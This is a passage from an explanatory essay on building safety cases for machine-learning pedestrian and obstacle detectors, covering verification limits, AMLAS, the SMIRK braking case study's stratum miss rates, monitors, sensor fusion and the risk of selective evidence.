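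Other methods use samples to bound the outputs of the unmodified network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) does this for networks that label every pixel, because exact tools do not scale to them. Such a guarantee holds with high probability for a random change from the range, which is weaker than a proof for every change. A detector that finds a pedestrian at 299 randomly chosen brightness levels could still fail in a narrow band that the samples missed.

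### One image, one model of the change

All these proofs start from particular images. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that for learned detectors, researchers can verify only local robustness, meaning robustness around given images. A proof for 1,000 photographs of pedestrians does not cover a new pedestrian, so the share of images certified is still a sample result and needs independent encounters, like any other test.

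The proof also covers only the modelled change, and a uniform shift is a poor model of a real night. The modelled changes can be tiny, too. For one of the competition's problems, which involves a moving indoor camera, the tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

The tools can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one tool and one such answer from the winner. On another set of problems, one tool reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The 200 claimed proofs are still accepted because nobody has produced a counterexample, but the problems were chosen so that counterexamples are hard to find. The organisers want tools eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds numbers, which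 can matter when a score is very close to the threshold.

Verifying the detector together with a network that generates images can extend a proof beyond single photographs. In one competition problem of this kind, the generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead. One of its inputs sets the distance to that vehicle, and four others control the surroundings. The detector has to estimate the distance correctly for every image the generator can produce within a given range of inputs. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 such properties and refuted 12. The images measure at most 64 × 64 pixels, and the proof applies to the real road only as far as the generator can reproduce it.

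## How does the evidence enter a safety argument, and what if sensitivity stays high?

Recordings, altered images, simulations, track tests and proofs each cover a different part of the claim that a detector copes with darkness or occlusion, and a safety case has to combine them. Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller claims add up to a larger one, and circles contain the evidence. Other shapes record the context and assumptions. A reader can start at the top claim and check, at each link down to the test reports, whether the lower element supports the one above it.

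### An argument for a pedestrian detector

Consider a car that drives itself in a city by day and at night, in dry weather and in rain. The top claim about its pedestrian detector could be:

In every stratum of the operational design domain, the detector's miss rate per encounter is below the limit and exceeds the clear-daylight rate by less than the sensitivity margin.

The context for this claim includes the confidence threshold, the limit on false alarms and the margin. The argument assumes that the vehicle's safety analysis derived these figures correctly, which needs its own support elsewhere in the safety case. The strategy is to argue stratum by stratum, and it takes five supporting claims:

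| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every attribute that matters | Domain definition, accident records, searches for weak strata, altered images, simulation | Nobody thought of the attribute |
| The labels are correct | Hand-checked samples for each label | Labels are wrong mostly for people the detector also misses |
| The test data resemble the road and are new to the detector | Random choice of places and nights, separate test team | All night recordings come from well-lit streets |
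| The rise in miss rate is within the margin in each stratum | Confidence intervals calculated from encounters | Testers counted frames as encounters |
| Detections lead to braking in time | Track tests at several light levels | The tracker drops a person after a few misses |

Altered images and simulation mainly support the claim about the list of attributes, because they are an inexpensive way to identify which attributes matter. They can support the claim about the margin only if testers have shown that artificial conditions, such as simulated night, harm the detector as much as real ones. Formal proofs can cover small gaps between the tested strengths of an attribute.

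The claim that the list of attributes is complete is the weakest of the five. Testers can check the other four by measurement, but testing the listed attributes can't show that none are missing. Such a list could easily omit reflective workwear, for example.

Existing standards are a sensible starting point for the list. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. They built their domain definition from standards on environmental conditions and human body measurements, and it includes factors such as illumination, airborne particles, occlusion and shadows. They treat the definition as provisional and extend it when a factor that first seemed irrelevant turns out to matter.

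The detector's own failures are the other source. If engineers collect 300 independent misses from randomly chosen drives and can trace every one to a listed attribute, then unlisted attributes cause fewer than 1% of misses, at 95% confidence. This evidence is limited because an engineer can attribute almost any miss to the light or the distance. A rare but deadly cause, such as a road worker's trousers, may also be absent from the 300.

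### Does the evidence really support the claim?

Burton and colleagues, who ran the experiment with masked pedestrians and feature maps, write the step from evidence to claim as an implication:

score on the test sample > target ⇒ probability of meeting the guarantee on all valid inputs > required probability.

An input is valid if it satisfies the assumptions in the detector's safety contract. The implication can fail, so they want a separate confidence argument for it that answers four questions.

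- Can the sample reveal the fault? If parked cars hide all the occluded people in a test set, it cannot expose a detector that fails when a branch hides the head.
- Is the sample representative of the conditions in which the car will drive?
- Does the measure track the real requirement? A miss rate per frame may not, because misses persist.
- Can the result be extended to the whole domain, including conditions that nobody has identified as a problem?

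Burton and colleagues apply these questions to ordinary test sets. A failure on realistic images is direct evidence of a weakness, but a good overall score can hide a systematic fault. The test images probably share the biases of the training images, and even a representative sample may not include the rare critical cases. Burton and colleagues also examine a method that proves a network is robust to inputs close to particular images, and find it unclear how this relates to performance on the road. They conclude that each existing method provides evidence of limited value, but a combination may be convincing.

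To combine evidence sensibly, it helps to sort it by what it measures:

- Direct estimates of the failure rate, such as the miss rate in each stratum or the results of track tests.
- Tests for particular weaknesses, such as brittleness under altered lighting. These show how far one can trust a failure rate beyond the conditions that produced it.
- Evidence that a measure taken during development works, for instance that adding night images to the training data reduced misses at night.
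- Evidence that a safeguard works while the car is driving, such as a monitor that recognises fog.

If a detector's first test results are good enough, it mainly needs the first two. The others become essential when engineers have to repair a weakness or work around it.

### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument while the detector is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version. The method has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a car that has to obey stop signs.

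1. Engineers derive what the car needs from the detector. In the example, it has to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames within 80 metres.
2. They translate this into requirements for the neural network, including a list of attributes over which it must keep performing.
3. They collect data to match, in separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Developers train the network, log their decisions and test it on the internal set.
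5. Testers who are independent of the developers check it on the verification data.
6. Engineers install it in the vehicle, test it there and monitor it in use.

The attribute list for the stop signs has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every combination that can really occur. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones. In the confidence argument, they have to show that synthetic rain is a fair substitute for real rain.

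The network must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 at all these levels. This measure covers all confidence thresholds, so a detector could score 0.90 and still miss more than 5% of the frames at the one threshold the car uses. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must justify the connection between the precision score and the miss rate. For a claim about sensitivity, a maximum miss rate at the car's threshold would be a simpler requirement.

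The verification data deliberately contain many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the share of failures among them is not the failure rate on the road. In the example's illustrative curve, the score drops below 0.90 at a fog strength of 0.5. If the domain excludes denser fog, the engineers may argue that the detector meets its requirement. They would first have to convert fog strength into metres of visibility, because weather stations don't report fog on the software's scale.

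Monitoring after release gives engineers another chance to find what is missing from the list. Hospital use of a prostate cancer diagnosis system with an AMLAS safety case revealed hazards that the design analysis had missed. In one, the system made the right diagnosis but marked too little of the diseased tissue.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. A Swedish group from industry and research built it so that anyone could study a complete safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) apply all six AMLAS stages to it.

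When the simulated radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor compares the contents of the bounding box with the training images. The car brakes only if they are similar enough. The monitor is meant to stop the car from braking for things like traffic cones, which the detector sometimes misclassifies as pedestrians.

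The operational design domain covers only straightforward country roads in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this simple domain, the safety case needs 34 separate documents and other items of evidence. Darkness, rain and parked cars are outside the domain, so the tests have no strata for them. The "occluded" stratum contains people whose bounding box touches the edge of the image, which happens when they walk into or out of view.

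The simulator's catalogue has eight pedestrian figures. The developers trained the detector on three, used two for their own tests and kept three for the final verification, which engineers from another company ran. Those three were a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Each went through 616 scenarios, so the 202,712 verification images of pedestrians come from 1,848 encounters. These are the miss rates that follow from the published counts:

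| Stratum | Images of pedestrians | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| At the edge of the image | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

SMIRK is required to have a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres, and its reported average is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult stratum, but show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them too, since nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away.

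Two other strata do not fit so well. The figure for people at the edge of the image exceeds 7% even without the monitor. Borg and colleagues call this expected and log it as a known error. This figure hardly affects the average because these images are only 0.5% of the total.

The construction worker is the more worrying case. The monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the worker. He appears in about 29,000 images within that range, so the complete system misses him in 8 to 9% of them, which is above the limit. The monitor probably rejected him because none of the three training figures wore work clothes. The verification report nevertheless concludes that SMIRK meets all requirements. A safety case with the stratum-by-stratum claim at the top could not have supported that conclusion.

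Another requirement is that SMIRK may miss the pedestrian two or more times in at most 1% of runs of five successive frames. With the monitor, 2.3% of the runs contained two or more misses, so SMIRK fails this requirement. The results tables, however, give the limit as 3% and count the requirement as met. If the misses had occurred at random, only about 0.4% of the runs would have contained two or more, so the misses are clustered. SMIRK's design makes this worse, because once the monitor has rejected an object, the software keeps rejecting it, so one false alarm can cancel the braking for a whole encounter.

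Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of levels. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres from the car. Four of the scenarios featured the construction worker, and the team repeated each with small random changes. Eight successes in eight runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, so these tests do not outweigh the result from the images.

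### A driverless train

AMLAS organises the argument by stages of development, while *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) organises it around a list of 22 known problems with machine learning, such as biased data and lack of robustness. Zeller and Schnitzer consider a driverless regional train that has to detect obstacles on the track, and try to show that the developers have dealt with each problem.

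They break each problem down for the train. Robustness, for instance, has to include fog and heavy rain, which would not matter inside a factory. They then set a measurable requirement, usually with a threshold. Often nobody can calculate how much a shortfall would affect the train's safety, so a group of experts has to judge where to set the threshold.

For four of the 22 problems, the project could not show that it had done enough. It had no adequate method to show that synthetic data are close enough to real data, or that the detector is reliable in rare situations. It did not address the network's uncertainty about its own outputs. Methods exist for detecting when operating conditions drift from the training data, but the project had not applied them to the train. The first two gaps matter most for sensitivity, because a claim that relies on simulated night data needs evidence that those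 data are close enough to real data, and a claim about rare combinations of attributes needs evidence that the detector is reliable in rare situations.

Zeller and Schnitzer treat the possibility that the objects themselves might change as irrelevant, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. But what people wear and ride can change. Zeller and Schnitzer also doubt whether SMIRK's argument is complete and detailed enough. Their own list of problems may be incomplete too, and they advise others to extend it where necessary.

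### What to do when sensitivity stays high

Suppose the detector's miss rate rises by more than the margin in night tests. The engineers can add training data, narrow the domain, or add a monitor or another type of sensor. Each remedy adds claims to the safety argument that need their own evidence.

If night images were rare in training, the obvious remedy is to add more. The retrained network is a new detector, so the old results no longer apply to it. The night recordings that revealed the weakness have now influenced the design, so the engineers need fresh ones for the final test. With a margin of 2 points and a daytime miss rate of 5%, that test requires another 1,470 encounters. They should also run the old and new versions on the same daytime recordings, since a detector that improves at night can get worse by day. If the extra images are synthetic, the final test still has to use real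 night recordings, because training on darkened images hardly helped the drone detector on real nights.

Excluding night from the operating domain removes the night stratum from the safety argument, which then has to show that the car recognises the boundary and responds in time. "Night" needs a definition that the car can measure, such as a light level, which would also cover tunnels and dark thunderstorms. The engineers have to report how often the car was still driving itself below that level and how long the handover took. Handing over in time is easier at dusk, which comes gradually, than at a bank of fog on a country road. In an ordinary car with automatic braking, the driver takes over the risk when the system switches off and has to know about it, but the ADAC found that not every car gives a warning. Automatic braking that switches off after dark is also unavailable when most pedestrian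 deaths in the United States happen.

A monitor can check for darkness or fog with a light or rain sensor, or compare camera images with the training data. Engineers then need the monitor's miss rate. Suppose it fails to detect darkness in 5% of night encounters, and the detector misses 6% of pedestrians at night. If the two errors are independent, the car misses a pedestrian without warning from the monitor in 0.3% of night encounters. To check that the errors are independent, testers have to measure the detector's miss rate in encounters where the monitor failed. Collecting 100 such cases takes about 2,000 night encounters.

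The monitor's false alarms need the same attention, as SMIRK's construction worker shows. When SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the car doesn't brake and leaves the situation to the driver. A driverless car should instead slow down for anything unfamiliar.

A monitor that works well for one task may also fail at another. The SMIRK team first gave their monitor the whole image, and it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But it could not tell cones from pedestrians, because a single object fills little of the image. They switched to a monitor that receives only the contents of the bounding box, so nothing in the published design monitors the whole scene. A car that must do both tasks needs two monitors, with separate evidence for each.

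Another type of sensor helps if it finds the people whom the camera misses. When the car brakes on a detection by either sensor, the probability that it misses someone is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(radar misses, given that the camera misses).

Suppose the camera misses 6% of pedestrians at night and the radar misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.3% of pedestrians are missed by both. But if the radar misses 40% of the people whom the camera misses, perhaps because a van hides them from both, that share rises to 2.4%. The radar's overall miss rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't show whether the errors are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the radar misses fewer than 1% of the people whom the camera misses, testers need 299 camera misses in which the radar detects every person. At a camera miss rate of 6%, that takes about 5,000 night encounters. Testers have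 to repeat the measurement in each condition, since dense fog, for example, can blind a camera and a lidar together.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. SMIRK brakes only if the radar and the camera agree, which reduces false braking but means that a miss by either sensor prevents braking. With the same invented figures, such a system would miss between 8.6% and 10.7% of pedestrians, more than the camera alone.

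### Do safety cases invite selective evidence?

Someone writing a safety case knows the conclusion in advance and looks for evidence to support it, so they may select favourable evidence without intending to deceive. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

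Machine learning developers have more room for selection than most engineers, because they can choose among many training runs, thresholds, measures and strata, and a favourable combination usually exists. Kurzidem and colleagues follow a development cycle in which engineers repeat training, testing and repair until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. This is reasonable because nobody can specify a person detector completely at the start, but a team that stops as soon as the results look good enough will sometimes stop because of luck. Templates for safety arguments carry a similar risk. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong place can be dangerous, although they see carefully written templates as a remedy.

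Defenders reply that a written argument makes selective use of evidence easier to catch, because a critic can attack a particular claim instead of a general impression of safety. SMIRK supports this reply, since its published tables show its weakness with the construction worker. But few carmakers publish anything comparable, and when they don't, only the company and its assessors can check the evidence.

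Another reply is to look for evidence against the claim. Burton and colleagues did this when they used their feature-map experiment to question the test data for their own detector. AMLAS requires testers to be independent of the developers and to choose verification data with an adversarial mindset. SMIRK had an independent test team, but the final report concentrated on children and passed over the worker. Independent testing is therefore not enough if the project decides afterwards which results deserve attention.

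The strongest protection is to fix a plan like Patel and Jung's before the final test and then report the results for every stratum, including those that failed. For SMIRK, deciding in advance to apply the 7% limit to each pedestrian figure separately would have revealed the problem with the construction worker.
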